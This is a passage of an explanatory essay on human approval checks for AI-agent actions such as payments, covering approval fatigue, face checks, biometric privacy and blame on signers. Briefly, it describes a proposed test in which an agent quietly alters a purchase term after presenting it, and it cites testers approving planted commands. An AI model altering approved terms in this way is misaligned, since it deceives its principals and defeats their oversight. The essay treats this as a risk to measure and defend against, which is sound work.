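Every method described here ends with a person checking a screen, and approval fatigue makes that check less reliable. According to Gervais, NIST's current guidelines no longer accept prompts on a second device that ask people to compare two codes and approve, because people may approve without comparing them. A face check makes approval slower and harder to fake, but it does not solve this problem because it directs the manager's attention to the camera rather than the account number.

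Sellers and critics agree that an agent should ask for fresh approval only when an action is hard to reverse or otherwise serious. Changes to the screen can also help, such as showing the account on file beside the new one. Experiments are needed to find out whether such changes work. Tsipursky proposes a simulation in which an agent presents a convincing purchase and then quietly changes a material term. The organisation would measure whether employees notice, whether the system cancels the approval, whether the executed purchase matches the approved version, and whether administrators can reconstruct what happened.

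This is still only a proposal. The closest measurement is Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, described earlier, in which most testers approved the commands. The dangerous text was already on the screen when they answered, so a signature would have accurately recorded their approval. People may do better with a payment, because its terms are short and familiar. The firm could test this by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch on two versions of the screen.

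### Biometric privacy and people the checks exclude

An employee can replace a stolen password but not her face. Oracle says its service doesn't keep the original facial images from enrolment. It says it keeps only encrypted embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) and stores them apart from other identity data. This would reduce the harm from a breach but not remove it, because the embeddings are designed to recognise the same person again.

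WebAuthn offers more privacy because the employee's own device compares her face or fingerprint and sends only the outcome. The evidence is weaker, however, because the firm learns that the device verified its user but not how. For most approvals, the added privacy seems worth the weaker evidence. Whichever method the firm picks, the approval record can refer to the outcome of the check without containing an image. The record still needs protection, because the terms of a payment or file transfer may be confidential.

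Some people cannot use a face check reliably, and others will object to one. Hardware keys also exclude people, such as those who cannot press a small button or who left the key at home. NIST requires a non-biometric alternative wherever a system authenticates people by biometrics. Gervais would require the alternative to have controls suited to the same action. This matters because an attacker will choose whichever route is easier. If the firm accepted a texted code from anyone who said the camera was broken, its face check would protect very little. A hardware key with a PIN is a better alternative for people who can use one, and a second approver could cover those who can't.

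### Blame on the signer

Yubico and iProov both promise "non-repudiation" or something close to it, meaning that a signer cannot plausibly deny having approved an action. This is more attractive to an employer than to the finance manager. If she approves a forged invoice from a screen that leaves out the account number, the firm will have a signed, timestamped record of her approval, but no such record for the people who designed the screen. That would make it easier to put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

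But a good record can also clear the employee. Her signature proves only what the table of claims allows, so she can still truthfully say that the terms were misleading or that she had no time to read them. Whether anyone believes her depends on what other records the firm kept. Tsipursky wants the record to include the version of the transaction that she saw, and the screen to give her a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. The firm should also record how many requests she received that day and let her keep a copy of what she signed. If the record showed that she received 400 requests and that the screen left out account numbers, it would be evidence against whoever designed the process.
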